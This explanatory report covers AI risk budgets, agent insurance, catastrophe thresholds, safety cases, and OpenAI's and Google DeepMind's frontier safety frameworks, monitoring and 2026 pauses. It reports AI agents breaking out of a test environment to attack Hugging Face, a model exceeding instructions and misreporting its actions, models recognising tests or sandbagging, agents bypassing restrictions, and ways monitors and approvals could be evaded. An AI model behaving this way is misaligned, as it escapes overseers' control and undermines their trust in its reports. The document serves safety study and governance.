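Suppose a small company has three purchasing agents. A and B buy materials, and C buys packaging. The budget is $20,000 for each agent, $30,000 for each of the two workflows, and $40,000 for the company. The totals in the table include the order under consideration.

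| Order | Charge | Agent total | Workflow total | Company total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, $30,000 | $15,600 | $15,600 | $15,600 | $15,600 | Accepted |
| B, $18,000 | $9,360 | $9,360 | $24,960 | $24,960 | Accepted |
| A, $9,000 | $4,680 | $20,280 | $29,640 | $29,640 | Refused: agent limit |
| B, $10,000 | $5,200 | $14,560 | $30,160 | $30,160 | Refused: workflow limit |
| C, $20,000 | $10,400 | $10,400 | $10,400 | $35,360 | Accepted |
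| C, $10,000 | $5,200 | $15,600 | $15,600 | $40,560 | Refused: company limit |
| C, $8,000 | $4,160 | $14,560 | $14,560 | $39,520 | Accepted |

The company has $480 left, enough for an order of about $920, so purchasing has mostly stopped for the day. If B's order falls through, $9,360 returns to the budgets and C can place the $10,000 order after all.

The four accepted orders are worth $76,000 and will lose $19,000 on average, less than half the company's limit. All seven together would have lost $26,250 on average, which is also within the limit. The company has turned away $29,000 of orders to protect itself against an unusually bad day.

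### What the simulation found

Mohammadi simulated the 50-agent company 300 times. With only the separate checks on each agent, losses exceeded the $250,000 limit in every run and averaged 2.4 times the limit. With the shared budget, they never exceeded it and averaged 0.48 times the limit.

In the paper, a fleet of 1,000 agents without a shared budget overshoots by a factor of 48, partly because Mohammadi kept the limit at $250,000 while increasing the number of agents 20-fold. The overshoot grew 20-fold as a result. A real company that added 950 purchasing agents would probably raise its limit, so the figure is less remarkable than it sounds.

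A more informative comparison is with a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once actual losses reach the limit. Losses ended slightly over the limit when loss data arrived instantly, and at 2.2 times the limit when it arrived late, because the agents had already placed the orders by then. An error budget has the same weakness, because it counts failures after they happen.

The shared budget also has drawbacks. It let through all routine orders before the price jump but only 14% of orders during it, and afterwards even routine orders had to wait for the budget to refill. Letting a human authority approve a limited number of extra actions brought activity after the jump back to 93%, but added $75,000 of exposure. Mohammadi doesn't count approved exposure as overspending. If the approvers are as tired as the people who tested Claude Code's permission prompts, approval could become a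 routine way to exceed the budget.

A bigger problem is that the budget is only as reliable as the charges made against it. When Mohammadi halved the charges, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, and the excess did not show up in the accounts. Charges four times too high were safe but allowed only 5% of the value that agents proposed to spend. Overcharging is at least noticeable, because people complain when their orders don't go through.

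Prices that are accurate on an ordinary day can also be too low in a crisis. In one test, the event that made all the agents buy also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, and losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. In the three-agent example, the accepted orders would lose $57,000 instead of $19,000, while the accounts still showed $39,520. Raising the charges once the crisis began helped only if the system detected it almost immediately. With a delay of a tenth of the crisis's duration, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs.

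To check whether agents act in unison, Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. When several agents met the same planted malicious instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action. This is good evidence that a shared trigger can lead many agents to act the same way. It doesn't show how often their losses also become harder to recover at the same time, which is what broke the budget.

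Like the limit on blocked actions in auto mode, the budget constrains the agents but not the company that owns them, which chose the $250,000 figure and can raise it at any time. Mohammadi offers no method for choosing the figure, and acknowledges that a company's tolerance for loss doesn't translate directly into a budget.

### Money, risk and human attention

The irreversibility budget covers possible losses but doesn't limit the human attention spent checking the work. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes an "agentic autonomy budget" for software development that covers both. It limits money (including computing costs), risk (including how far a failure could spread and whether anyone can reverse it), and human attention.

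The budget should include human attention because agents can produce work faster than people can review it. Bhati cites a study of more than 100,000 developers in which autonomous agents increased the number of code changes by 180% but releases by only 30%.

The proposal is to choose the plan with the highest value of

expected value − λ·(cost) − μ·(expected loss from failure) − ν·(human attention)

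while obeying any mandatory security and reliability rules. The three Greek letters are weights that each organisation sets for itself.

Suppose an agent can finish a $1,000 task for $50 of computing, with an expected loss of $300 from mistakes. Two hours of review would reduce that loss to $60. If λ and μ are both 1 and an hour of attention costs $100, the plan is worth $690 with review and $650 without it. If reviewers are overworked and an hour costs $200, the value with review falls to $490, so the company should skip it.

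That result is reasonable for a typo on a website, but it would be alarming for a payment system. The formula gives risk a numerical weight, which a large enough weight on something else can always outweigh. Only the mandatory rules act as limits, and Bhati leaves those to the organisation. Bhati proposes the budget but reports no experiments. Nobody yet knows whether managers could estimate these quantities well enough for the formula to beat their own judgement.

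### Insurance as a price on trust

An owner who sets its own risk budget has little to lose by underestimating the risk, while an insurer who does so loses money. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the insurer's incentive in its Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying agents and compensating their users.

For jobs such as writing a report, where the user risks only the fee, a third party holds the fee until someone has checked the work. For jobs such as trading, where the agent needs the user's money before anyone can judge the result, an underwriter estimates the chance of a loss, quotes the user a premium, and may require collateral from the company providing the agent. If the job fails in a way the policy covers, the user gets compensation. A user who refuses the premium, or whose provider refuses to post collateral, can still go ahead but must sign to accept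 the whole risk.

In their simulation, the deposit is a share of the user's money that climbs steeply once the estimated risk passes a chosen midpoint. The premium covers what the deposit doesn't:

premium = estimated chance of loss × (money at risk − deposit) × (1 + the underwriter's margin)

For a $10,000 job, with the midpoint at 20%, a moderately steep curve and a 20% margin, the terms would be as follows.

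| Estimated chance of loss | Deposit from the provider | Premium from the user |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,824 | $491 |
| 10% | $2,689 | $877 |
| 30% | $7,311 | $968 |
| 50% | $9,526 | $285 |

The worst agent has the cheapest insurance because its provider has put up nearly all the money. The deposit is a better signal of trustworthiness here than the premium, and a user who trusted an agent because its premium was low would make a serious mistake.

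Hua and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated jobs with an average failure rate of 15%, which they did not try to match to real agents. With accurate risk estimates and no margin, insurance reduced users' losses by 61%, but the underwriter went broke. A 10% margin kept it solvent. As the margin rose to 100%, the share of users who bought insurance fell from 45% to 13%.

When the underwriter missed every risk, it offered insurance for free, and 82% of users signed up. Their losses fell by as much as 91%, but the underwriter ended about $67,000 in debt. A real underwriter would eventually stop paying claims, and users would discover that they had never been protected. Popularity is therefore a poor test of an insurance scheme. Hua and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is estimating the risk, and Mohammadi's budget failed at the same step.

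The advantage of insurance over the other two schemes is that an outsider with money at stake can refuse to cover an agent. But the user can override that refusal, and no payment makes up for a large enough disaster. Mohammadi and, separately, Hua and colleagues have tested their ideas only in simulations, so there is no evidence yet on how either idea performs with real losses.

### Why AI developers rarely state a probability of catastrophe

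The possible losses from a purchasing agent can be measured in money. AI developers also have to decide whether to release models that might help someone build a biological weapon, a risk that is much harder to quantify. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that developers defined their limits by capabilities, or what a model can do, and did not appear to state how likely or severe a harm they would accept.

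A developer can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen. To turn the result into a probability of deaths, the developer also has to estimate how many people would try, how many would succeed without the model, and how many the authorities would stop. These estimates are hard to make because there are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which have intelligence on who might misuse them.

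Even with perfect estimates, someone would have to decide how many expected deaths a model's benefits could justify. I expect few companies to volunteer an answer. But as Koessler and colleagues point out, a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk even if it never states a number.

### Numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should write down how much risk they will accept. A company that chooses its limit after seeing the risk estimate can always set it high enough to make the estimate acceptable, and fixing the limit in advance makes this harder. Expressing risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also show whether a company was tolerating far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. They concede that estimates alone would reveal this.

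Another advantage of numbers is that, unlike capability thresholds, they can be added up. If ten developers each accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is about 1 in 1,000, but nobody could see that from any single developer's policy. This is the purchasing agents' problem on a larger scale. US rocket launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, and replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

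The main objection is that estimates of rare events are weak. By the rule of three, demonstrating a yearly risk below 1 in 10,000 from experience alone would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Developers would have to calculate the risk from its parts, as aircraft engineers do, but they lack comparable data on those parts.

This leaves plenty of room to adjust the result. Suppose a biological attack requires five steps, and an assessor gives each a 20% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is about 1 in 3,100, which exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the assessor lowers each estimate to 10%, the chance falls to 1 in 100,000 and the model passes easily. Either estimate may be defensible for any one step, but over five steps the choice between them changes the result 32-fold. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different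 assessor. That would make deliberate tuning harder, though it wouldn't help if all five assessors were too optimistic for the same reason.

Capability thresholds have the same problem. A company can choose easier tests or put less effort into bringing out a model's abilities, and deciding which capabilities are too dangerous already involves an unstated guess about risk. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a reassuring risk estimate, but less of a reason to avoid making one.

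Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. The risk numbers should "inform", but not "determine", those decisions. Under this approach, a company's risk limit isn't binding. The company could find that its estimate exceeds the limit and proceed anyway because the benefits are large or the estimate seems unreliable.

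The FAA's approach to its one-in-a-billion figure suggests a stricter rule, under which developers would stop a release if the number was bad but would need more than a good number to go ahead. Developers could also compare the limit with the top of their range of estimates, so that uncertainty counts against release. Mohammadi's ledger blocked nearly everything when its charges were four times too high, which shows how restrictive this might be. With today's estimates, the top of the range could easily be 100 times the middle, and a company that followed the rule honestly might not be able to release a frontier model at all.

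## Safety cases for training and deploying AI

A developer that can't calculate a credible probability of catastrophe can still write a safety case, which sets out in an organised way why it thinks a model is safe enough and lets other people look for mistakes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a model as well as deploying it, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

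### A case for running an agent overnight

Suppose the payments company wants its agent to pay invoices from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m., when nobody is at work to review them. Payments are final once the bank sends them, so a check the next morning can't recover the money. A short safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent may work overnight without review, because a bad night will cost at most $20,000, which the company accepts |
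| Setting | Sunday to Thursday nights, one bank account, the current model, and two tools: an invoice reader and the bank's payment system |
| Argument | The bank refuses to pay out more than $20,000 a night. The agent can't raise this limit. An accountant reads the log at 8 a.m. and stops the agent if anything is wrong |
| Evidence | The bank's contract, 50 attempted overpayments that the bank refused, the list of the agent's permissions, and the share of planted errors that the accountant found |

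Laying the case out this way makes its weaknesses easier to see. The bank's limit covers a single night, and only the accountant prevents a second bad night. If she overlooks a fraudulent supplier for a week, the company could lose $100,000.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system they are responsible for and its environment. If the company left the accountant outside the boundary, nobody would ask who reads the log when she is on holiday. If it put the whole bank inside, it would have to answer for fraud by the bank's staff. Long adds that safety arguments usually cover intended use and leave out deliberate attacks. That omission would be serious here because the agent reads documents from strangers, and a document could contain planted instructions.

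The case holds only for the stated setting, and quite ordinary changes can void it:

| Change | Effect on the case |
|---|---|
| A new model | The bank still enforces its limit, but a more capable model might find a way to raise it, so the company must test this step again |
| Access to email | The agent could ask the bank or a colleague to raise the limit |
| A second bank account | The possible loss in one night doubles to $40,000 |
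| Work on Friday and Saturday nights | Nobody reads the log until Monday, so a fault could cost $60,000 |

A useful safety case lists the changes that void it and names someone who has to stop the agent when one occurs, because people could make any of these changes without thinking of it as a safety decision. For example, an office manager might add email access so that the agent can chase late invoices.

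### Piper Alpha and the Nimrod review

Safety cases come from industries where a single accident can kill many people. In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. After a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, Britain made it illegal to operate an offshore installation unless the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, had accepted its safety case. Operators had previously been able to point to compliance with general rules, but now they had to work out the hazards of their own platform and argue that they had dealt with them. Nuclear operators also write safety cases, often with numerical targets.

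The standard warning about safety cases concerns the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a hot-air duct.

BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave considered it the best chance anyone had to notice the danger, but called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and didn't make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read BAE's reports.

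A team can easily write a bad safety case in good faith. If it already believes the conclusion, it will collect supporting evidence and stop looking when it has enough. Haddon-Cave suggested calling the documents "risk cases" to discourage this, and wanted them to be short and written by the people who run the equipment. His review is also a warning about outside approval, which was useless when the outsider didn't read the safety case.

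### Three arguments that a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into types that people still use. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it is trustworthy and won't try. The paper adds a fourth type, deference to credible AI advisers, for when AI systems are much more powerful. This type depends on the third, because someone must first show that the advisers are trustworthy.

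The simplest argument to support is that a model is unable to cause the harm. The developer lists the ways the model could help cause it, picks tasks that each way requires, and shows that the model fails at them. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues, some of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote a template for such a case about cyberattacks. But the argument stops working as models improve. OpenAI now rates its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, so it would struggle to argue that Astra lacks the skill to cause harm through cyberattacks.

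In an argument from safeguards, the developer accepts that the model could do harm and tries to show that something would stop it, as the bank's limit does for the payments agent. The big advantage of this argument is that nobody needs to know the model's goals. Testers can attack the safeguards directly, although a capable model may find a way around them that the testers missed.

The third argument has to rest on the model's behaviour or on some understanding of its motives. Developers would like to combine it with the second by multiplying the rate of harmful attempts by the rate at which safeguards miss them. If a model attempts something harmful in one task out of 1,000, and safeguards miss a tenth of the attempts, harm should occur in one task out of 10,000. This calculation assumes that attempts and misses are unrelated, which may be true of a model that misbehaves by accident. But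 a model that chooses when to misbehave would act when the safeguards were weakest, and they could miss far more than 10% of those attempts.

### When the model recognises the test

As with the monitored workers in James's model, a clean record is weak evidence if an AI model can tell tests from real work and behaves better in the tests.

Say that a model recognises a share q of its tests and always behaves well in those. After n tests without a failure, only the unrecognised ones provide any information, so the rule of three gives

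upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / (n·(1 − q))

With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03% if the model recognises none of them as tests. If it recognises 99% of them, only 100 count and the bound rises to 3%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. A trustworthy model and one that behaves well only in tests would both produce a perfect record, so the record is not evidence for one over the other.

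Developers also don't know q. They can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing so. Records from real use are informative about everyday mistakes, but less so about a model that would misbehave only when it had a rare and valuable opportunity, because the records may not contain one.

The argument from inability is also weaker if models can recognize tests, because a model that knows it is being tested for dangerous skills could fail on purpose. In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to address this by testing for the skills that such deception needs. They gave models five tests of their ability to get around oversight and eleven of their understanding of their own situation. None of the models did well enough to cause concern, and the researchers used this result to sketch a safety case that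 the models couldn't successfully scheme against their developers. Outside reviewers later raised problems with the case that limited which decisions it could support. Even without those problems, it would apply only to models that still fail the tests.

### Putting a number on confidence

Anyone who has to approve a safety case will want to know how confident to be in its conclusion. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate this. Most assign a number to each piece of evidence and combine the numbers step by step up to the main claim. Some use Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of each claim from the probabilities of the claims that support it. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which has separate scores for the evidence for a claim, the evidence against it and the evidence that is missing.

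The method used to combine confidence scores can greatly change the result. Suppose a safety case covers ten independent hazards, with 95% confidence that the company has dealt with each one. Multiplying the scores gives only a 60% chance that it has dealt with all ten, while averaging them gives 95%. If nobody has looked at the tenth hazard and its score is zero, multiplication gives zero for the whole case, but the average is still 85.5%, which could hide a serious hazard such as a fire risk on an aircraft.

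Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 of these proposals in a 2017 paper, *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*. They altered the proposers' published worked examples and found that every technique could give implausible results. The proposers had rarely tested their techniques by experiment or against past cases, and usually offered only one example in which the answer looked sensible. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on such numbers to approve a critical system until someone had validated them.

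That validation would be hard to get. Showing that cases with a score of 99% are wrong no more than 1% of the time would require about 300 such cases with known outcomes and no failures. Far fewer than 300 safety cases exist for frontier models, and a case can be wrong for years before anything happens.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby replied in 2022 with a method that doesn't reduce confidence to one number. Reviewers first check whether the conclusion must follow if the evidence is good. They then record every doubt raised, how it was resolved, and which doubts remain. Probabilities can still describe the strength of the evidence, but they can't make up for a gap in the logic. An argument that left the tenth hazard unexamined would fail the first check, whatever the other nine scored. The method answers the objection about hidden gaps fairly well, but somebody still has to judge which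 remaining doubts are acceptable.

In 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried this method on a frontier AI safety case, an argument that a model was unable to help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put numbers on their confidence, but the attempt exposed weaknesses that they could then fix. They also had language models produce the estimates over several rounds, as a panel of experts would. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be inaccurate if the models all overlook the same thing.

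A rough figure for confidence is still useful for checking an impressive claim about risk. Let c be the probability that the case is right and y the chance of a catastrophe if it is. Assuming the worst if the case is wrong,

chance of catastrophe ≤ (1 − c) + c·y

If a developer's confidence in its safety argument (c) is 99%, and the chance of disaster if the argument is sound (y) is one in a million, the upper bound on the risk is about 1%. Better engineering that cuts y to one in a billion would leave the bound at about 1%, since nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is mistaken. The bound is pessimistic, because a faulty argument doesn't guarantee a disaster. But a developer who wants to claim a risk below 1 in 10,000 needs either more than 99.99% confidence in its argument or a good account of what would happen if the argument failed.

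### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases on 28 September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that a safety case should be in place before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Covering training makes sense because an agent can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face from a test environment.

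OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its guidelines therefore list what a future case should contain, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice internally when it published them.

Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the details. A case should cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model, and how it monitors what the model does. The company should also track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. The rest is mostly about people:

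1. Someone writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to it.
2. Senior leaders then review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
3. If an urgent safety alert goes unacknowledged for too long during training, the run pauses automatically.
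4. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI immediately starts its plan for pausing all the affected runs.

The dissent report directly remedies what went wrong with the Nimrod, if its writer has enough time and standing to report unwelcome findings. The veto also helps. If each of three reviewers had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, letting any one of them veto the run would stop it 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a majority vote. But the three work for the same company and face the same deadlines, so they will tend to miss the same flaws.

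Only the automatic pause has a trigger that software can observe and a consequence fixed in advance. But staff can prevent the pause by acknowledging the alert, even if they haven't solved the problem. The fourth rule depends on somebody deciding a discovery is serious enough to threaten the case. OpenAI does discourage people from avoiding this decision, since the senior leader in charge of a run is personally responsible for its safety case, and safety work counts in performance reviews.

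### Where Google DeepMind requires a case

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its frontier safety policy since May 2024. In February 2025 it described a safety case step for models that people might misuse (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), also requires a safety case for some uses inside the company.

The requirement depends on what a model can do. Google defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless further protections are in place. The levels for misuse cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation. Two others cover AI research. A model reaches one if it has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other if it could fully replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at a similar cost. Lower "tracked" levels cover significant but less severe harm.

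| Level the model has reached | Before external release | Before high-risk internal use | Before further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, misuse | Safety case | No case | No case |
| Critical, AI research | Safety case | Safety case | No case |
| Tracked | Risk assessment only | Risk assessment only for stealth and situational awareness | No case |

High-risk internal use includes automating AI research and building the company's own security systems. Google asks for a safety case later than OpenAI's guidelines would, because it lets a model continue training without one. Google has separate rules for protecting the model from theft during development.

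Surprisingly, Google does not require a safety case at its tracked level for stealth. A model reaches this level when Google can no longer rule out that, without extra protection, the model would significantly undermine human control. Such a model might also recognise when it is being tested, so Google seems to need a careful argument at this point. Instead, it promises periodic risk assessments, and it skips the extra protection if it judges the model very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. The level for accelerating research refers to a model that "has been used" to speed up progress, so the acceleration may be well under way before the safety case is due, though Google sets earlier alert levels to give some warning.

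Google also allows a misuse case to rely on what other companies' public models can do, an argument that isn't among Clymer and colleagues' four types. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing another adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer argued this way, each could cite the others and nobody would have to show that the total risk was acceptable. Such a case should lapse if the rival withdraws its model or improves its safeguards.

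When Google updates a model after release, it repeats the full capability assessment if the new version is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google decides whether each condition is met. The policy also defines adequate protection as protection that brings risk to an "acceptable level", but does not specify that level.

### Who accepts a case

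An offshore operator needs the regulator to accept its safety case before it can produce oil, but frontier AI companies mostly accept their own. OpenAI's senior leaders review its cases, though Bu reports that an internal oversight body, such as the board's safety and security committee, should be able to see the case and that auditors should have enough access to check it. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name, whereas in 2025 it gave three internal councils as examples of the bodies that would approve its response plans. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, describes the new section on governance as thin and notes how much still depends on internal judgement.

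AISI would be an obvious outside reviewer of safety cases because it is a government body with experience of testing frontier models. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, presents the institute's argument that these cases can help show decision-makers whether a system is safe, and could help companies keep their safety commitments to governments. It also lists open questions about how to write and use safety cases. But AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers, and wants to work with them on good practice that might later become formal standards. So AISI can tell a company that its safety case is weak, but can't refuse it.

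Some people in the industry want to give outside auditors that power, and would halt a company's development until it had answered the auditors' objections. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects this to fail because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model that is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies would carry on much as before, with the auditors' approval. Westover also objects that a company could pass every review of its deployments and still have its methods stolen, and that companies would have a reason to avoid tests in which their models might behave badly.

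The Nimrod case supports the worry about stamps of approval. As a temporary alternative, Westover suggests a simpler rule, such as banning companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. An inspector can check a model's age far more easily than the quality of an argument, but the rule would delay safe and dangerous models equally. It could still serve as a minimum while auditors learn which safety cases deserve to pass. Westover still wants risk assessment to inform the pace of development.

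No developer is publicly known to have refused or delayed a deployment because of a published safety case. The nearest example is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra on the day it released its guidelines. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reported that, in tests, the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI attributed the decision to its researchers' concerns, but it didn't publish a failed safety case for the model or say what the bar was.

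The lack of examples is weaker evidence against safety cases than it may seem, because companies have reason to publish a case that supports a release and little reason to publish one that failed review. If OpenAI's leaders vetoed a training run next month, outsiders might never hear of it. Developers could correct this by publishing how many cases their reviewers rejected or sent back, along with the dissent reports for the models they released.

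## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the training pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted work on its strongest models several times in 2026 and later explained why. These pauses are unusually good evidence on whether a frontier safety policy, meaning a developer's published rules for handling severe risks from its models, affects what the developer does. OpenAI released the first version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The second version, from April 2025, still seems to be current, though OpenAI promised a revision in August 2026.

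### What the High and Critical levels require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and as Critical if it could create new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

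| Level | Cybersecurity threshold | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Have adequate safeguards before deployment |
| Critical | The model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits of every severity without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Also have adequate safeguards during development, and halt development until it has specified what those safeguards are |

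Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, safeguards are adequate if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't put a number on that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the parts on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model and makes a recommendation. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he appoints, makes the decision. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

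The framework also has an escape clause. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's, so how far it can lower them depends on the least careful developer. Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had made an announcement, but they would mostly have to take its word on the other conditions. There is no public sign that OpenAI used the clause in 2026.

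Since May 2026 OpenAI has also had a *Frontier Governance Framework* that addresses legal requirements such as those in the European Union's AI Act. The two documents overlap, but OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

### The pauses of July and August

Most of the pauses followed incidents in which agents got past restrictions meant to contain them.

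| When in 2026 | What OpenAI paused | What prompted it | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | Internal use of a long-running model | Unwanted behaviour during use | Several weeks before 20 July, in limited form |
| After 20 July | Frontier models in research clusters, if they could run code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | One workload at a time |
| Late July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
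| By mid-August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber results | 28 August |
| 7 August | Astra work below a new security standard | Critical threshold | As each workload met the standard |
| September | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Incident of 20 September | By 23 October |

The long-running model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited use inside the company revealed failures that its tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access to the model. Its existing controls approved or blocked one action at a time, as Claude Code's auto mode does. But a series of actions can produce a result nobody would have approved, even if each action looks acceptable. OpenAI built a monitor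 that reviews the whole session to address this. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to bypass a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, but it published no miss rate. The user who can dismiss an alert is also the one waiting for the work, so tired users could again let bad actions through.

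OpenAI published this account on 20 July. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the same day, OpenAI discovered that a large group of its agents was attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by halting frontier inference (running models rather than training them) for the riskiest work in its research clusters. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and then decided case by case which work could resume. Late in the month, it began the two-week pause in reinforcement learning.

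The next case was Astra, an unreleased model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. It paused any Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection against theft of the model. Pausing was sensible because, if Astra did have Critical capability, waiting for proof would have meant developing it under weaker rules.

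Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities. Axios also reported that OpenAI would eventually release Astra, so OpenAI expected the threshold to delay the release but not prevent it.

### What OpenAI monitors and what it costs

OpenAI used the pauses to extend its monitoring, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. The system works in stages:

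1. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step.
2. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators that use more computing power. They look at the model's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern.
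4. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm.

The last step has a good default: staff who can't decide have to pause. Even if everyone meets the targets, though, an agent could keep working for an hour after the system first detects something, which would be 600 actions at ten a minute.

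Before the summer, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor some runs in which models used tools. Tools matter because a model without them can only produce text.

| | Work that OpenAI monitors |
|---|---|
| Before the Hugging Face incident | Mainly internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning runs, but not all training or inference with tools |
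| From August | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all inference with tools for Astra |
| In November | All internal uses with tools, and most other internal and external uses |

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, 1,000 units of compute would cover about 833 units of work and the 167 units needed to monitor it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers.

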